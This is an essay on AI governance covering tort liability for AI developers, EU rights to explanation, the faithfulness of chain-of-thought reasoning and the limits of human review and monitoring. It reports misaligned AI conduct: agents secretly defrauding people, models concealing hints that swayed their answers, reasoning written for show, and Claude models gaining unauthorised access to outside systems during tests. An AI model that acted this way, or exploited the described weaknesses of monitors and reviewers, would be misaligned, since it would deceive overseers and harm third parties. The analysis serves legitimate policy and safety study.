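Outsiders often find it hard to tell who in a large organisation contributed what to a bad decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can avoid the problem by holding either the whole organisation or the person at the top responsible. Bovens thinks it is fairer to judge each individual by what they did, but this requires the forum to find out who did what.

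Many people and several organisations contribute to an AI product. One company trains a model, another adapts it, a third builds a product on it, and a customer decides how to use it. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up sold mainly to Westerners and that ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. Ball expects that anybody harmed by a business using Manus would sue Anthropic, as the easiest target, regardless of its share of the fault. The threat of a lawsuit would then put the most pressure on the company from which damages are easiest to collect, even if another company could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

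Some victims will not know that AI was involved. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never find out about the system, let alone who made it.

A claim against the developer is even harder to win when a malicious user caused the harm. American courts tend not to hold a company liable for other people's misuse of its product if it could not have foreseen that misuse. AI companies publicly warn about misuse, so van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would find it foreseeable. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings. Each state also has its own tort law, so the same AI company might be liable in one state but not in another. Nuclear law is stricter. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point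 out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a nuclear operator is liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate, and they want a similar principle for AI.

Ball disagrees with making developers pay for the misuse of AI. If a fraudster uses the telephone to cheat thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. He thinks AI will support so much of what people do that making developers pay for misuse would be like charging them for the harms of civilisation itself. I think the phone comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot may write the fraudster's words, while a phone company only carries them.

 

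A phone company cannot tell a fraudulent call from an honest one without listening in, whereas a developer that hosts its own model already handles every request.

A law can help victims by sparing them from working out each company's share of the fault. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states that the campaign group Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, would make the companies behind a defective model jointly and severally liable. A victim could collect the full amount from any company whose conduct was a legally sufficient cause of the harm, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. The bill would also cancel contracts in which a developer makes its business customers cover its liability.

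### Whether lawsuits discourage safety research

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat of lawsuits could make frontier AI more dangerous in one respect, by discouraging developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. For this reason, he concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He still defends negligence as the best basis for suing AI developers, because it is flexible and takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people.

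Suppose a developer is considering an expensive test of whether its model could help somebody make a virus more contagious. If the test finds a danger, a plaintiff may later use the report as evidence that the developer knew about it. If the developer never runs the test, its lawyers can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Society relies heavily on developers for this kind of information. Ramakrishnan argues that no change to the liability rules would adequately solve this problem, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to make sure developers look for risks and reduce them.

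Liability law can solve part of this problem. A court can treat the failure to run an obvious test as negligence, so ignorance is not always a good defence. The Future of Life Institute's bill would direct courts to consider whether a developer's testing before release was reasonable. Developers would have to keep their test results for at least six years, and a court could hold any missing records against them. This would make it riskier to skip a standard test. It would do much less to discourage skipping a test that nobody outside the company has thought of, and Ramakrishnan is most concerned about new and poorly understood risks.

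Strict liability also reduces a company's incentive to stay ignorant, because the company must pay regardless of what it knew. It still has a reason not to keep detailed records, since they could help a victim prove that its model caused the harm. It is difficult to measure how much testing the fear of lawsuits prevents, because companies do not publish the tests they decided not to run.

### The defence of liability

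Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, thinks AI governance should rely mainly on liability. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Officials need some agreement on the size of the risk before they can require a licence or a particular safeguard. Liability needs no such agreement, because companies pay according to the harm that actually happens, and they pay little if AI turns out to be safe.

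Liability also protects people who have no dealings with the company. A stranger whose identity an AI agent steals can't respond as a dissatisfied customer would, by taking their business elsewhere. The prospect of paying damages also gives a company a reason to keep looking for cheap ways to prevent harm, whereas a regulation gives it little reason to do more than the regulation requires.

Weil prefers strict liability because he expects courts to apply negligence too narrowly. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been safer for everybody else. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built a system that nobody fully knows how to control.

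He helped to design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which nobody can be proved careless. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities. The user could not have known, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. The bill would make the developer liable if the agent's behaviour would be a tort if a human did it, and if neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the behaviour or could reasonably have foreseen it.

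Weil's claim that liability scales with harm is true only up to the amount a company can pay. A firm with $1 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $100 billion. Defenders of liability have proposed punitive damages and compulsory insurance to address this problem.

Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's loss. They can make up for the chance that a firm escapes liability. If victims win only half the time, courts can double the damages. But this also works only if the firm can pay. For the firm in the table that has $10 billion, a court would have to order $20 billion.

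Weil defends a more ambitious version in a forthcoming article, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. When a small accident reveals that a company was risking a much larger one, the court would charge it for the larger risk as well. Suppose the firm with $1 billion also has a 10% chance of causing a $20 million accident, and the same $30 million precaution would halve that chance. The firm could not pay $9 billion of the harm from the disaster, which at a probability of 1% is an expected shortfall of $90 million. The small accident is ten times as likely as the disaster, so a court could recover the expected shortfall by adding a tenth of the $9 billion, or $900 million, in punitive damages for the small accident. The precaution would then save the firm 5% of $920 million, or $46 million, plus the original $5 million. That is more than its $30 million cost, so the firm would take it.

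This works only if small accidents come before large ones and have the same cause. If the small accident were half as likely, the court would need to add $1.8 billion, which the firm does not have. The court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has not happened. Liability then loses much of what made it attractive to Weil, because a judge or jury has to settle the disagreement about risk that liability was supposed to avoid.

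Compulsory insurance would make an insurer's money available to pay for the harm. If the law required the firm to have cover for the full $10 billion, an insurer charging only the expected loss would charge $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. The firm would then spend $30 million on the precaution to save $50 million. Shavell warns that this depends on insurers being able to see what precautions a firm takes. If they cannot, compulsory insurance would make the firm less careful, because it would pay the same premium either way and gain nothing from a precaution that is worth $5 million to it without insurance.

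Insurers would therefore need to inspect AI developers, much as a regulator would, before setting a premium, and they have no record of AI disasters from which to calculate one. They also have limited funds. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap limits what victims can recover but not the damage an accident could do. Insurers can also withdraw from a market. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine manufacturers, day-care providers and towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all.

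Shavell also discusses taxing the risk itself. The firm would pay $100 million in advance, or $50 million if it took the precaution, and it could afford either. But the government would have to know the probability of the disaster, so the tax has the same weakness as Weil's punitive damages.

### Combining liability with rules, or trading one for the other

Liability and regulation can each make up for what the other lacks. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) finds that when companies cannot predict how much care a court will demand, negligence alone leads to the wrong amount of precaution, and that a safety standard set in advance can correct this. The standard should be lower than it would be if regulation were the only tool, because the threat of lawsuits pushes companies to do more than the minimum. A regulator might require tests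 for a short list of known dangers and rely on liability to encourage further precautions.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that the argument needs one more assumption, which they consider mild. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to use both liability and regulation, namely that money cannot fully compensate for death or serious injury. These results from simplified models support combining the two, but legislators cannot use them to determine how strict a rule for AI should be.

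Other economists would reduce liability for companies that follow the rules. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that because courts make mistakes, unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from doing useful things. The loss is greatest when society gains more from the activity than the company does. They suggest that a government should assess companies' risks in advance and set standards on that basis. Meeting the standards would sometimes protect a company from lawsuits entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalties.

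Ball proposes a trade of this kind for frontier AI. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary for developers. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped from a test and began defrauding people. If a licensed organisation was negligent, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer certified by that organisation would lose its immunity. This is meant to discourage developers from all choosing the most lenient organisation.

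The trade would use the fear of lawsuits to get developers to accept checks before anybody is harmed. But immunity is only as valuable as the liability it removes. If the $10 billion disaster came from misuse, the firm with $1 billion would expect to lose at most 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, by remaining liable. It would not spend $30 million on the precaution to avoid that loss unless certification also spared it many smaller lawsuits or helped it win customers. Immunity, like liability, is therefore a weak incentive to prevent disasters that a firm could never pay for, because the firm cannot lose more than it has.

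Victims would also lose, because a person harmed by a criminal who used a certified model could usually sue only the criminal, who may have no money or may never be found. Ball answers that an industry exposed to unpredictable verdicts could lose months of progress to a single bad ruling while the United States is competing with China. This argument concerns liability's cost to the industry and leaves open who should bear the victims' losses.

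### Chatbot lawsuits and the new European rules

American courts are already hearing claims that chatbots harmed people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first that Ramakrishnan lists, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on the company's app. In May 2025, more than a year after his death, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. In August 2025 the parents of another teenager sued OpenAI in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide.

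State attorneys general, who have warned AI companies about harm to children, can also sue on behalf of the public. Their suits don't depend on every victim discovering what happened and finding a lawyer, which reduces one weakness of liability in Shavell's comparison, that companies can escape suit. OpenAI is also large enough to pay for harms of this size, so if liability can deter any AI company, it should deter OpenAI here.

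There is some evidence that lawsuits lead companies to add safeguards. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. The company was also under other pressure, because the case had attracted heavy press coverage and federal regulators had begun an inquiry into chatbots and children. The controls may protect other teenagers, but the possibility of being sued had not led OpenAI to introduce them earlier.

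The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

The directive addresses several of the difficulties in tracing harm. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the victim shows that this is likely but the case is too technical for them to prove it without excessive difficulty. A manufacturer owes a victim the same amount even if someone else, such as a hacker exploiting a flaw, contributed to the harm.

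But the directive lets individuals claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to their property or private data. It does not cover purely financial losses. A woman humiliated by a fake sexual image would have to show medically recognised psychological harm. In the hospital example, patients whose health suffered could claim, but the hospital could not. The patients would still have to prove that a chatbot that writes a break-in program on request is defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

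The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but abandoned it in early 2025. The remaining product liability rules do not require AI developers to carry insurance, so a victim who wins in court can collect only what the company is able to pay.

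## Explanation: why understanding an output may not stop its harm

The threat of damages can change what a company does before anybody is hurt. A duty to explain has a similar but weaker effect, since a lender that must give reasons for refusing a loan may avoid refusing one for reasons it would be embarrassed to give. But the usual argument for explainable AI is that people who understand an output can control its effects. That depends on the kind of explanation they get, when they get it and whether they can act on it.

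### Four things called explanation

Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application. The bank may send the applicant a statement of reasons, saying that her debts were too high for her income. An analyst may also estimate how much each input contributed to the result. One popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records how the software's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results.

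If the software is a language model, it may have written out its reasoning before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. Researchers in a field called interpretability can also measure activity inside the model for signs of what it is computing.

| Explanation | Whom it mainly serves | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | The person affected by the decision | After the decision, usually on request |
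| Statistical account of the inputs | Developers and auditors | During testing, or after an output |
| The model's written reasoning | Users and monitors | Just before the final answer |
| Evidence about internal workings | Researchers with access to the model | Whenever somebody does the research, possibly before model release |

A model's written reasoning can explain an output only once the output exists, but a monitor can read the reasoning in time to hold the answer back. The law has so far focused on statements of reasons.

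### Rights to an explanation in European law

The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

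The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

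According to the Court, the explanation is mainly meant to let people respond to a decision and contest it. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, similarly says that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Explanations therefore mostly help people seek redress.

*Article 86* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) also gives people the right to ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. The consumer group BEUC, which campaigned for the right, wants it to help people challenge decisions about things such as credit, insurance, jobs and housing (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

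The new right covers only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, except critical infrastructure, and applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right will probably have limited practical effect for these reasons.

The start date of Article 86 is also unclear. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, and without them it is hard to say which systems Article 86 covers.

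These rights suit a refused loan, where the person harmed is the person the decision was about, but they fit the earlier hospital example poorly. Nobody used AI to make a decision about the patients, so they have nothing to contest. The chatbot wrote the break-in program for the attacker, who has no complaint. The full explanation would be that the chatbot wrote the program because somebody asked for it and the safeguards failed. The developer could use that explanation to repair the safeguards, but only after these patients had been harmed.

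### The explanation arrives late

An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by not giving CK meaningful information. The firm then provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the firm had already done enough. CK went to court again, and in 2022 the Viennese judges asked the Court of Justice for guidance. The Court answered in February 2025, more than five years after the 2019 ruling. Its answer did not end the dispute, because the Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the case.

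A phone company can still offer a contract years later, so a late explanation may be useful, but it is much less useful when the harm happens quickly. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer a request. By the half-life formula used earlier, if half of the remaining harm happens every two days, only about 0.003% of the total harm is still preventable after 30 days. With a half-life of 60 days, about 71% is still preventable. Even then, the explanation prevents harm only if somebody uses it to withdraw the output or change the system.

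However, an explanation can come with the output or before it. A bank could generate its reasons together with its decision, and a model's chain of thought comes before its answer. The remaining problems would affect even an instant explanation.

### The explanation is unfaithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually drove the output. The explanation CK received may not have been faithful. The Viennese court saw clear signs that the firm's information was wrong, because it showed that she had very good credit, while the actual check had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

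The court's expert listed what the woman would need to understand and verify her credit score, including the data used, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. Such a check is possible for a credit score with a known formula, but a large language model computes its answers using billions of numbers, and nobody can give the user a comparable list.

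Statistical methods such as LIME try to fill this gap with an approximation. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that these methods cannot support a real challenge to a decision. Two nearly identical applications can get the same result but very different explanations, and an applicant who disputes one of these explanations is disputing an approximation produced by a separate procedure. The paper is conceptual and takes its evidence of this instability from earlier work. An approximation can still help a developer look for suspicious patterns across thousands of cases, where one misleading explanation matters less.

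Written reasoning looks more promising, because the model produces it on the way to its answer. Researchers test its faithfulness by asking a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

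In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge the hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then ran a larger test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, using only hints that pointed to wrong answers. A text hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relationship to model size.

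| Hint | Share of influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The higher average does not show progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was more lenient, and the model may have changed. The overall rate also depends heavily on the method of judging. A second method applied to the same 10,276 cases gave a rate of 82.6%.

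A user who reads only a model's final answer has much less to go on than a monitor who reads its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked for words that suggest a reference to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one. In 55.4% of cases, these words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. These figures are rough, because a word such as "source" or "consistent" can appear for other reasons and the search would miss a paraphrase of the hint, but the gap is wide enough to support the comparison.

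AI agents pick up influences from more places than the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with clues to the user's own views. The clues came either in the user's message or through a tool, as they would if an agent looked up somebody's email. The researchers then measured how often an answer followed the user's views without the reasoning stating a decision to do so. This rate is

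U = F × (1 − D)

where F is the share of answers that follow the user's views and D is the share of those answers whose reasoning discloses the decision. Across the models, F averaged between 0.43 and 0.58, depending on how the clue arrived. If F were 0.5 and D were 0.6, one answer in five would be silently tailored to the user.

Every model disclosed less when the clue came through a tool, even though the text was identical. The difference in D ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate this difference. This is a problem for oversight of agents, which get much of their information through tools.

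Planted hints are artificial, but the 2025 paper *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model justifies the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and give plausible reasons each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

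How much this matters for safety is disputed. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can describe the steps a model took and still leave out something that influenced it. A monitor also needs only enough of an account to notice danger. In *Lie to Me*, Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Such a model would look unfaithful on average but could still be easy to monitor for harmful influences.

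Many hazardous outputs can be identified without knowing the model's reasons. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers is dangerous whatever led the model to write it, and a filter can examine the program itself. Faithful reasoning matters more when the output looks harmless. If an agent recommends a supplier because of instructions hidden in an email, the recommendation may look ordinary, and the only warning could be in the reasoning.

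Interpretability could help here because it does not rely on the model's own account. Young describes work by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who measured models' internal activity and found that they often settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning. Such evidence can reveal that some of the written reasoning was for show, but it does not by itself identify what produced the answer.

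### The explanation persuades people to accept a wrong output

Even people who get an explanation before acting may not use it well. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for cases where someone accepts an AI system's incorrect output. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. In principle, an explanation should reveal that the output is wrong.

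In the influential 2021 paper *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

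Later experiments with language models found much the same. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that, in a large preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the system cited sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself.

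*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received AI advice based on several kinds of data. When the advice was right, adding explanations increased the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, 40.0% corrected it without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference is small enough to be chance, so explanations could make people somewhat worse at catching errors, or slightly better.

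Explanations can therefore improve decisions on average without protecting anyone from the bad ones. If the small drop in corrections is real, this experiment's results imply that explanations increase the overall share of correct decisions whenever the advice is right more than about a third of the time. With advice that is right 90% of the time, the gain would be about four percentage points. But all of that gain would come from cases in which the system was right, so the average is the wrong measure when the few wrong answers could kill somebody.

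The design of an explanation affects whether it helps people catch an AI system's errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which causal explanations helped people notice that a system was unreliable, while misleading text and images together made its errors more convincing. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that people also rely less on wrong advice when they have more to gain from checking it. A hospital might do better to give doctors time and sources to check a diagnosis than a fluent paragraph defending it.

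All these experiments concern people who want the right answer. The attacker in the hospital example wants a working program and needs no persuading to use it. But a reviewer deciding whether to release an output might be swayed by a convincing argument from the system that the output is safe. This would add to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own.

### The explanation is itself hazardous

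Explaining why something is dangerous can teach a person how to do it. A detailed account of a software flaw helps the maker repair it, but also helps an attacker exploit it. A language model's reasoning can also contain hazardous details that its final answer leaves out. In *Lie to Me*, Young cites safety assessments of DeepSeek-R1 that found worrying material in the reasoning behind apparently harmless answers. If a service shows users the reasoning but filters only the answer, they can still see those details.

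Explaining a refusal has a similar risk. The Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. This helps a loan applicant who learns that she would have qualified for a smaller loan, but the same kind of explanation could help someone whose request for attack code was blocked get past the filter.

The Court's approach to trade secrets offers a partial solution. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which should weigh the competing interests and decide how much the person may see. An AI developer could likewise give a regulator the full reason for a refusal and the user a vaguer one. But this would disadvantage honest users. For example, a hospital's own security tester who was wrongly refused help would have little information with which to contest the decision.

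### Explanations that can stop a release

The case for explanation is much stronger when the explanation comes before release and somebody can act on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One system, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma patients in the data had done better because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them.

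The project's most accurate system was a neural network whose rules nobody could read. The researchers decided not to use it on patients, because it might have learned the same pattern or others like it. An explanation had exposed a fault while they still had time to avoid the harm.

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose that before deploying a system, a company must show a licensing agency that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The company would bear the burden of proof, so a system it could not justify would stay off the market.

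Justification demands more than explanation. A lender can accurately explain that its software marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods and still have no good justification for doing so. Justification in advance also avoids some of the problems described above, because it comes in time to prevent harm. The agency can run its own tests instead of trusting the company's account, and it can keep hazardous details confidential. A well-written case could still mislead the agency's staff, which is a reason for them to do the testing.

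The proposal is easiest to apply to a system with one job, such as scoring loans. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer cannot justify each one separately. Given the limits of current tests, the developer would find it even harder to show that no user could get a hazardous output from the model. A licence also covers the whole system, so it cannot determine whether a particular output should be released.

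Leonelli proposes building the justification into each decision. Experts would draw up a Bayesian network, a map of the relevant facts and the probabilities that connect them. For a claim for state benefits, these facts would include the applicant's employment, income, residency and contribution record. A language model would read the application and suggest a value for each, and the network would check whether the values fit together. If the model had recorded an applicant as having no job but a full-time salary, the network would flag the conflict and the model would process the application again. The applicant could then challenge a specific step in the recorded reasoning.

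This design has no working system yet, and Leonelli describes the translation between ordinary language and the network as unsolved. The design also requires experts to write down in advance what a sound decision looks like. A benefits office can start from its eligibility rules, but nobody has comparable rules for every program a user might ask a chatbot to write.

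## Oversight after generation: reviewers, monitors and incident reports

The critics' third premise also includes a doubt that people who check an AI system's work reliably stop hazardous outputs. What checking can prevent depends heavily on when it happens. Only a reviewer who must approve an output before it takes effect, such as a doctor signing a prescription drafted by software, can hold that output back. People or programs that monitor outputs already in use can interrupt a series of them and protect the people whom the later ones would have harmed. An investigation after a complaint or an accident can change only what happens next time.

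Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, distinguishes between systems whose outputs people can override and systems that need a person's sign-off before taking certain actions. The difference matters most when the reviewer is busy or asleep, because a system that can only be overridden acts anyway, while one that needs sign-off waits.

Seck tested a sign-off design on 11 appeals by patients whose insurers had refused to approve a treatment. Two ordinary agent designs each made five or six wrong decisions without alerting a reviewer. Seck's design made no unflagged errors, because it sent the cases it got wrong to a person. But 11 cases is a very small sample. A system that sent every case to a person would also have done just as well on this measure, so the amount of reviewers' time a design uses matters too.

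### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can prevent harm only if she sees the output in time, can tell that it is hazardous, has the authority to stop it and has a reason to use that authority. In the hospital example, somebody at the chatbot company would have to read the break-in program before the user got it, recognise it as an attack rather than a legitimate security test, and be free to block it without asking a sales manager.

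A reviewer may have only a weak incentive to block a program. If she blocks a harmless one, the customer complains the same day, whereas the harm from approving a dangerous one may come months later, and nobody may ever trace it to her.

A reviewer who does fairly well on each condition can still miss many hazardous outputs. If each of the four conditions holds for 90% of these outputs, and failures are independent, she stops 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of them.

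### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the conformity assessments described earlier, these duties start in December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists.

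| Condition | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the output in time | Overseers must be able to monitor the system | Whether anybody has to look at an output before it takes effect |
| Being able to judge it | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its outputs and stay aware of automation bias | How long they get for each output and how many errors they have to catch |
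| Authority to stop it | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or halt the system | Very little |
| A reason to use that authority | Nothing specific | Whether their employer rewards or punishes them for stopping things |

The Act is strongest on authority. It generally lets overseers override a system, but this has no effect unless they do so. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out a wanted person in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

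Ben Green criticised rules of this kind before the EU adopted the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two main flaws. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and often override its good advice. Second, the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, while the blame for its errors shifts to the front-line staff who are supposed to catch them.

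Experiments support Green's doubts about people's ability to catch errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time, those with moderate experience 25%, and the most experienced 46%.

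Training in AI does not solve the problem either. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors, all with such training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who got error-free advice. This makes Article 14's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias look weak, because these doctors had good reason to be aware of it.

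Neither experiment tested people whose only job was to find hazardous outputs, who might be more suspicious. But errors were common in the experiments, at 30% of the main set of mammograms and half of the cases, whereas a safety reviewer may see hundreds of harmless outputs for every dangerous one, which makes it harder to stay alert.

A mediocre reviewer is better than none if the system is going to run anyway. Suppose a system makes 100 harmful errors a year and its reviewers catch 46 of them, the rate for the most experienced radiologists. People then suffer 54 errors instead of 100. But if the agency adopted the system only because it had promised reviewers, the reviewers helped to cause those 54 errors. Whether that is worse than having no system depends on how many mistakes the agency's staff made without it.

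Green proposes moving the check earlier. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public could review both before the agency went ahead. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not require an experiment showing that the people who will do the job can catch the system's errors.

### How many reviewers it takes

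Even excellent reviewers can approve only so many outputs. If a service produces N outputs a day, each review takes m minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for h hours a day, the number of reviewers it needs is

N × m / (60 × h)

The table uses illustrative figures of a million outputs a day and six hours of work per reviewer. A popular chatbot produces far more outputs a day than that.

| Share of outputs reviewed | Reviewers needed at 2 minutes each | Reviewers needed at 10 minutes each |
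|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,556 | 27,778 |
| 10% | 556 | 2,778 |
| 1% | 56 | 278 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 28 |

A hospital that produces 200 AI-assisted scan reports a day can realistically review them all, since three people could do it at five minutes per report. For a chatbot, an automated filter has to choose which outputs reviewers see, and they cannot stop anything the filter misses.

Even a small shortage of reviewers creates a backlog that keeps growing. If the service in the table sends 1% of its outputs to review, at two minutes each, but has only 50 reviewers, they can handle 9,000 a day while 10,000 arrive. After a month, the backlog is 30,000 and a new output waits more than three days for review. The company can hire more people, make its customers wait or cut each review to 1.8 minutes. Cutting review time is the cheapest option, but if the company keeps choosing it as the service grows,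 reviewers end up with too little time to judge the outputs properly.

Monitoring has the same problem. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for similar cases. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them. At five minutes each, reading those would take 581 people a year of 220 six-hour days. Anthropic used Claude to review them instead.

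This kind of search mostly finds what its designers choose to look for. Anthropic reported on 9 September that it had found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins it already knew about. Nearly three weeks later, the company found a much milder incident of a different kind in its logs.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

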